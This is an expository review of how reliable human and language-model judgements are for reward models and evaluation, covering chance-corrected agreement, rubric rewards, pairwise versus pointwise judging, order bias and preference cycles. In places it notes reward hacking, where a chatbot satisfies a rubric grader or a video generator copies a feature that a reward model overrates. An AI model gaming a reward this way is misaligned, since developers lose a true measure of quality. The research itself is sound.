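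Annotators agreed on 89% of the resulting yes-or-no answers, but this figure overstates how reliable the labels are. Two people who choose neighbouring levels of clarity still match on three of the four questions, so they would match on 89% of the answers even if they chose the same level only 56% of the time and neighbouring levels otherwise. The figure also includes agreement by chance. If 90% of the answers to a question are yes, two people answering at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, and 89% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.39.

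He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoScore*, appear to have had much worse results with ratings. Their raters scored videos from 1 to 3 on five aspects, and kappa was below 0.1 for two of them in a trial with 100 videos:

| Aspect | Matching scores | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 79% | 0.09 |
| Consistency over time | 70% | 0.56 |
| Amount of movement | 91% | 0.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57% | 0.13 |
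| Agreement with facts and common sense | 73% | −0.09 |

For visual quality, 79% agreement with a kappa of 0.09 implies that chance would have produced about 77% agreement. That happens when raters give most videos the same score. In an earlier trial with 30 videos, kappa for the same aspect was 0.37. Comparing VisionReward's 89% with a kappa below 0.1 therefore means comparing a figure not corrected for chance with the lowest of the corrected figures.

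Ratings can also be very consistent. In He, Jiang and colleagues' *VideoScore2* (2025), trained annotators scored videos from 1 to 5 on three aspects, and alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos. The full collection included both poor and excellent videos by design, which makes agreement easier.

The checklist is useful for another reason, because it shows where a score comes from. VisionReward's score is a weighted sum:

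score = w₁ × (1 if the first answer is yes, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 if the second is yes, otherwise 0) + …

Yes-or-no answers describe each video, and each answer has a weight that sets how much it matters. Xu and colleagues found these weights by fitting the answers to people's pairwise preferences, including judgements of 1,795 pairs of videos.

In Xu and colleagues' own test, their finished model picked the video people preferred 72.1% of the time, compared with 54.9% for VideoScore. On an outside test, the gap was smaller, at 74.4% to 71.4%. The two models had different training data and different starting models, so these gaps do not measure the benefit of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy did rise as the researchers added questions to the checklist.

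### From pass or fail to pairs

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built pairs from single labels in *SoliReward*, whereas KTO's developers split pairs into single labels. Their annotators watched one generated video at a time and marked it pass or fail on three points: whether bodies and objects kept a plausible shape, whether movement obeyed physical laws, and whether the video matched its prompt. The software then paired videos that passed with videos that failed, even if their prompts differed.

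In the usual method, annotators compare two videos made from the same prompt. Lian and colleagues object that the two are often about equally good, so annotators have to choose arbitrarily. Allowing ties doesn't fully solve this, because annotators then have to agree on how small a difference must be to count as a tie.

To test this, they had five annotators use both formats:

| | Pass or fail | Comparison |
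|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Matching answers | 77% | 55% |

This result runs against most of the evidence in favour of comparison. The same people did both tasks, and they agreed more on the binary labels. But the two percentages are not comparable. The kappa for comparisons implies that chance agreement was about 30%, which requires at least four possible answers, so annotators probably had to say how much better a video was. Kappa would then treat "better" and "slightly better" as a complete disagreement.

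The sample also seems to have been small. When every annotator labels every item, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa only by a correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the gaps between the published values suggest fewer than a hundred items in each format. The spacing of the items also matters, as it does with difficult words. Two similar videos are hard to compare, while many single videos may be obviously deformed or obviously fine.

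Lian and colleagues then trained reward models on pairs made from the pass-or-fail labels. Pairs from the same prompt gave almost the same accuracy (76.8%) as pairs from different prompts (76.7%). The advantage of mixing prompts is therefore practical, since a developer can use a prompt that produced only one video. The researchers did not train a model on direct comparisons, so this experiment does not show that pass-or-fail labels make better training data.

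They also added pairs in which both videos had passed and treated them as ties. If the reward model scores the two videos d points apart, then

loss for a tie = −½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

When two passing videos are labelled as a tie, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, if the reward model scores them equally, and rises to 1.13 if their scores differ by 2. Without these ties, the reward model could give a few passing videos extremely high scores because of some irrelevant feature, and a video generator trained with it would learn to copy that feature. Adding the ties barely changed the reward model's accuracy (77.6% to 78.3%) but raised the generator's score for realistic people from 0.869 to 0.900. Adding ties between failed videos as well lowered that score to 0.870, presumably because one failed video can be much worse than another.

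The reward model reached 76.0% accuracy when trained to predict pass or fail, and 78.5% when trained on pairs. Binary labels can therefore be a good way to collect judgements even when a model learns better from them with a pairwise loss.

### Rubrics for chatbot answers

Developers now use similar checklists, called rubrics, for text. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, measures how well chatbots respond in conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met.

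A rubric can also supply the reward in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer, and then calculated

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

An essential criterion had a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and one about avoiding a common error 0.9. If a rubric has one of each, an answer that meets only the essential and important criteria earns 1.7 / 2.9, or 0.59. An answer that misses only the essential criterion earns 0.66. A weighted sum can therefore reward an unacceptable answer more than an acceptable one, which loses the main advantage of binary labels. ClinConsensus partly avoids this by giving no credit to answers that meet too few of their 30 criteria.

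The best method in the study did not add up binary labels at all. It showed the judging model the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. These are the scores of chatbots trained with different kinds of rating, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
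| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8 points without a reference answer and 4 with one. Because every method in the table used ratings, the gain comes from the specific criteria, not a binary format. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which probably favours chatbots trained with one. In separate experiments, the relative gain over plain ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench but only 7% on multiple-choice science questions.

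Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether an answer is concise. The list did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it left out what a particular question required.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check against a known target from those that need judgement. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model compare two answers under a rubric instead of scoring each alone. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the total rubric score is still only a proxy for quality, so a chatbot may learn to satisfy the grader without giving better answers.

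### When people agree on yes or no

Binary labels are most consistent when the criterion is concrete, the annotators share a threshold and few items are borderline. Even experts can still disagree often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two for each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and random answers at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 35% of cases, so chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about 0.37.

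The physicians agreed no more than the readers who marked difficult words. But their judgements cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians might agree more on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so adjusting each physician's threshold would hardly reduce the disagreement. AI graders can still have different thresholds. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade one model's answers, and Gemma's scores were 6.9 points higher than those OpenAI had published for that model, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations.

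Yet both graders agree with physicians about equally well. This agreement is usually measured by macro F1, the average of two F-scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". *LiveMedBench* (2026) explains that plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time on HealthBench, but its macro F1 would be 0.44. Gemma scored 0.698 and OpenAI's grader 0.709, while physicians scored 0.672 when MeditronFO compared them with each other. Graders with similar agreement scores can still have different thresholds for "met", so developers should compare chatbots only under the same grader.

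Clearer wording and fuller information reduce disagreement somewhat. Physicians disagreed slightly more about criteria with evaluative language. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a rate of 20% to 39%. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Each of these factors explained only a few per cent of the variation in disagreement.

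How concrete a criterion is also determines what a "pass" means. Lian and colleagues advise asking whether two items that pass could still differ in quality. Videos with no deformed bodies are equal on that criterion, but two attractive videos may differ greatly in how attractive they are. A pass for attractiveness means only that the video is above someone's threshold, so a rating or a comparison would record more information.

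Borderline cases probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. If physicians always agreed on clear cases and answered borderline ones at random, two physicians would disagree on half of the borderline cases, so 45% of all cases would have to be borderline to explain this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found the most disagreement about answers of middling quality, but that result partly follows from their method, because they measured quality using the same physicians' labels.

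A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion did little better than chance at predicting which cases would be disputed. A developer therefore needs at least two labels for an item to find out whether it is borderline. For *GenVideoLens* (2026), a collection of AI-generated videos, annotators independently answered yes, no or not applicable to questions about defined flaws, and expert reviewers then examined the videos with low agreement. *GenVideoLens* reports a kappa of 0.68.

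## Language models that score one answer or compare two

Language models now compare pupils' essays, rank images for a robot arm and check chatbot answers against rubrics. Developers also have them judge whole answers from other chatbots by scoring each answer alone or comparing two. In a 2025 test, irrelevant features such as a confident tone changed about four times as many verdicts when models compared answers as when they scored them. But answers often get the same score, so scoring's apparent resistance to these features may come partly from failing to distinguish the answers. In a 2026 study of advice, two models agreed with each other far more when comparing than when scoring.

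### Asking a model for a score or a comparison

Developers use model judges mainly because human judges are slow and expensive. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge 32,000 chatbot replies in a single training run.

To get a single score, the developer gives the judge a question, one answer and a scale. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 1 to 7 and took the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, the result is 6.4.

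For a comparison, the judge is given two answers and replies A, B or C, where C means a tie. Many judges favour one position, either first or second, regardless of which answer is there, so researchers usually ask again with the order reversed. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders. If a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55% and the answer narrowly wins. Other researchers record a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

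### Adding a distraction to the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested both formats on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. They recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. They then had an OpenAI model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and told it not to change the answer's facts or mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

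The researchers tested ties on a different collection, which had 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as including certain keywords. Both answers in a pair followed all the rules, and the researchers told the judge to consider only those rules, so a tie was the correct verdict.

| Judge | Flips, comparing | Flips, scoring | Ties on equal answers, comparing | Ties on equal answers, scoring |
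|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The larger judges were no harder to distract than the small ones. All four are open models from Meta or Alibaba and are now old. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because they strongly favoured the answer in one position, did not provide the probabilities the study needed, and had written or edited some of the answers.

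Distractions could also change a leaderboard. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

Some flips may not have been mistakes. The experiment had no neutral rewrite, and a newer model rewriting an answer by LLaMA-13B may make it clearer without changing the facts. The instructions for flattery also asked for courtesy and encouragement, which many users would value. These problems affect both formats, so they do not explain why comparisons flipped more often.

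### Resistance or insensitivity

Comparing two answers can reveal a bias that scoring them separately misses. Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 5.4 and 5.6, which round to scores of 5 and 6. An assertive tone then raises the judge's impression of the weaker answer to 5.8. In a direct comparison, that answer now wins, so the verdict flips. With rounded scores, both answers get a 6, and the change to a tie does not count as a flip even though the tone affected the judge just as much.

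Tripathi and colleagues do not say whether they rounded the scores. Weighted averages such as 6.4 would rarely tie, so tie rates of 85% to 93% suggest that they rounded them or used the most likely score instead. They also do not say how they handled pairs whose scores tied before the rewrite. If half the pairs had tied and stayed in the count, a flip rate of 9% would mean that 18% of the pairs that started with a losing answer flipped.

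The researchers treat the ties as a strength, which is reasonable for answers that follow the same rules. They did not report ties for MT-Bench, where the answers differed in quality, so their flip rates do not show whether the judge was resistant or just insensitive to differences in quality.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of resistance. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three. Scoring and comparison both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was made assertive, comparisons lost much of their accuracy, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. Insensitivity can't explain the stable scores, because they usually identified the better answer before the change. But broken formatting rules are easier to count than most differences in quality.

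With harder material, ties can hide many differences between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but judged them tied in only 3.9% when comparing them directly.

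About 87% of the pairs that GPT-5 scored as ties (3,662 pairs) had different scores in the existing reference data. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its own scores did not show, though this result depends on the quality of the reference scores.

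Language models can also pick a winner between two answers they score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in each format. On a ten-point scale, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Both judges still picked winners when comparing the answers, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts went against their own majority for that pair. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so the 13.6% includes order effects as well as randomness. On average, 11 verdicts were enough for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

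A model comparing two answers tends to pick one, which is useful when there is a real difference and harmful when there is none. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between scoring and comparing in how well models matched human judgements of replies to hate speech. Many models gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs tied and kappa was 0. But Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores for coherence, and these gave a kappa of 0.353, compared with 0.245 for its comparisons.

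A judge can also reason about each answer separately before comparing them. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that comparisons amplify judges' preference for long or authoritative answers. Adding the separate reasoning step improved results on a test designed to mislead judges and did better than single scores on MT-Bench.

### When two judges agree

Kumar and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot to give different kinds of advice in different situations. A person in crisis may need comfort, while someone who is deceiving themselves may need to be challenged. The judges therefore had to assess a reply on how soothing or challenging it was, and on how well it helped the person face reality and make their own decision.

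For separate scores, the judge rated each reply alone on both dimensions. Software then measured how far those scores were from the scores of a human-written reply to the same person. For comparisons, the judge always saw the chatbot's reply beside the human one and rated whether it was, for example, harsher or warmer. The scale ran from −2 to 2, so each rating gave both the direction and the size of the difference. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

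Two judges, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, assessed six replies to each of 300 situations. Their results correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies and 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. They agreed 88% of the time with comparisons, and 75% with scores, on which of two replies was closer to the human reply.

Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of judgements k needed for a reliability of 0.8, if one judgement has a reliability of r:

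k = 4 × (1 − r) / r

The formula gives 4 × 0.64 / 0.36, or about seven calls per reply, for scores and 4 × 0.29 / 0.71, or about 1.6, for comparisons. The actual reduction in calls may be smaller, because a comparison result that averages two orders already uses two calls. The formula also assumes that errors are independent across judgements, but repeated calls to one model can share a bias.

Comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, at 73% compared with 63% to 69% for scores.

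The judges' separate scores were much more reliable for general quality than for a reply's approach. The results for quality correlated at 0.59 for replies from the same chatbot and 0.78 for replies from different chatbots, compared with 0.36 for approach. Kumar and colleagues do not give a corresponding figure for comparisons of quality, so these results do not show which format is better for judging it.

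The advice study does not contradict Tripathi and colleagues, because resistance to irrelevant features and agreement between judges are separate properties. Two judges that always chose the more assertive answer would agree perfectly, but both would be easy to mislead. The judges also had different tasks in the two studies. Tone was a distraction when the judge had to check formatting, but it was part of what Kumar and colleagues wanted to measure.

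Two judges can agree and still be wrong. In one study, both judges predicted that the best version of the trained chatbot would be less harmful than the original, by an average of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. But 159 people with experience of giving advice rated the trained version's replies 0.21 points more harmful.

More consistent judgements did not improve the trained chatbot much either. In one part of the study, the researchers trained the same model either on rewards from comparisons or on rewards from separate scores. Its approach matched the target 32.2% of the time with comparisons and 30.1% with scores, up from 23.6% before training. The 2.1-point gap is only slightly larger than the typical variation between each method's three training runs.

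### Order effects in older and newer judges

The order of the answers barely affects some judges' choices but strongly affects others'. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 models judge pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, which corresponds to a split of about 69% to 31%. Reasoning models and the most capable models were generally less affected by order. But this measure can miss order effects, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others may still have an even split.

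In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) instead checked how often a judge picked the same text when the order of the pair was reversed. They used 200 school reading texts that teachers had compared for difficulty and 200 pupils' essays with human ratings. Five of the six judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, were consistent for 73% to 84% of pairs. The sixth, Google's Gemma-3-4B, was consistent for only 22% of pairs of reading texts and 34% of pairs of essays.

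Most of the inconsistency was in close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the reading pairs closest in difficulty and 96% of those furthest apart. When its verdict changed, it had favoured the first text in 97% of the reading pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs, so a fixed correction for one position would have made one of these results worse.

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking, since opposite verdicts cancel out and the texts belong near each other anyway. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, overall consistency correlated with the accuracy of the final ranking at 0.56, which was not significant, while consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90. The same six judges supplied all 12 results, so this evidence is only suggestive. It also applies to ranking a varied collection, whereas a developer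 choosing between two similar chatbot answers has only a close pair to judge.

Strong order effects persist in some fairly recent models. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the order of the summaries affected the verdict of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a much weaker preference for the second position.

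The newest judges are less affected by the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. It also tested other distractions, such as false citations, padding and claims that most people prefer one answer.

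To separate these effects from randomness, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs. If a false citation changed 10% of verdicts and a plain repeat changed 3%, the citation's effect would be 7 percentage points. They also added some of the distractions to the better answer, because a judge that penalizes citations makes mistakes only in those cases.

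They compared these judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The decision models cost 37 times less but were more biased overall, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge. All the tests used comparisons, so they do not show whether the newest models would resist distractions better when scoring each answer alone.

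Formatting also misleads model judges more than it does people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the version of an answer with headings, lists and similar formatting 57% of the time, while four of five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. In the same study, judging each pair in both orders helped with ordinary answers but lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on a test where one answer was clearly better. On that test, discarding verdicts that changed with the order also discarded correct ones.

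### How often comparisons form a cycle

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in comparisons of answers from three chatbots at a time. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and called it twice for each order.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, contradictions occurred for 4.0% of questions when the three chatbots differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of how similar the chatbots were. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are contradictory cycles, so choosing at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

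Tripathi and colleagues found contradictions in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. But Brocai and Becker found practically no full cycles for any of their six judges. They counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the answers, which removed most of the weak preferences, the ones most likely to form a cycle. The remaining inconsistencies were usually cases in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but the judge still distinguished A from C. That can be sensible, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

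Contradictions about single questions matter less when a leaderboard averages over many questions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots and found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's average verdicts, but the ranking still depended on which chatbot all the others were compared against. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the ranking's correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

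This method needs 20 new matches, each covering all the questions, to add a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20. Xu and colleagues reduce the number to five by choosing opponents near the new chatbot's estimated rank, much as a Swiss tournament does, and get nearly the same results.

### The cost of judging long lists

A model can also rank a whole list in one call. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, studied this for bias in text, meaning wording that unfairly favours or disfavours someone. They first simulated judgements of 1,000 texts whose true scores they had set. The simulated judge usually chose correctly between texts whose scores were far apart and made more mistakes when the scores were close.

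Pairwise comparison took 12,000 calls over 24 rounds, and each text appeared 24 times. Lists of ten took 300 calls over three rounds, and each text appeared three times. Haak and Schaer counted each list as five pairwise calls because it contained five times as much text, so the lists took the equivalent of 1,500 pairwise calls. The final rankings were almost equally accurate, with correlations of 0.92 for pairs and 0.93 for lists. The two methods also ordered a similar number of pairs, 12,000 for pairwise comparison and 13,500 for lists, because each list of ten contains 45 pairs.

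The eightfold saving therefore comes from reading each text less often. It depends on the judge ranking ten texts nearly as accurately as it compares two, which a simulation cannot establish. Haak and Schaer checked this with real models on 3,673 sentences from news articles that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased:

| Judge and method | Times each sentence appears | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
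| GPT-5-nano, pairs | 24 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5-nano, lists of ten | 3 | 0.784 |
| GPT-5-mini, lists of ten | 3 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5-mini, each sentence alone | 1 | 0.792 |

GPT-5-nano lost very little accuracy with lists, which supports the simulation. But judging each sentence alone took even less reading and was nearly as accurate. Haak and Schaer did not test whether judging each sentence separately three times, which would take about as much reading as the lists, would have closed the remaining gap. They turned the rankings into labels by calling every sentence with an above-average score biased, a rule that would fail if nearly all the sentences were neutral.

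On a second collection, of Reddit posts about social groups, GPT-5-mini's scores for single posts correlated with the human labels at 0.542, and its rankings at 0.537. For the more hostile posts, the rankings correlated slightly better than the scores (0.536 against 0.505). The researchers doubt the quality of these labels, which were made by converting categories such as "critical" into numbers.

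The number of calls matters even more in training, where a developer may have to judge many answers to every question. Comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders takes 56 calls, while scoring each answer takes eight. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads the whole group in one call and gives every answer a score and a rank. Landesberg found that comparisons were better for choosing between two answers, but that with four answers, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring each answer when the test accounted for the computing each method used.

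The other answers in a list can also change how a judge ranks two particular answers. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank answers A and B alongside a third answer, then replaced the third. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70B model and 10.5% for the 8B model. When the third answer came first in the list, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The Plackett-Luce model rules out such an effect. However, some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since the researchers do not report how often A and B changed places when the list stayed the same.
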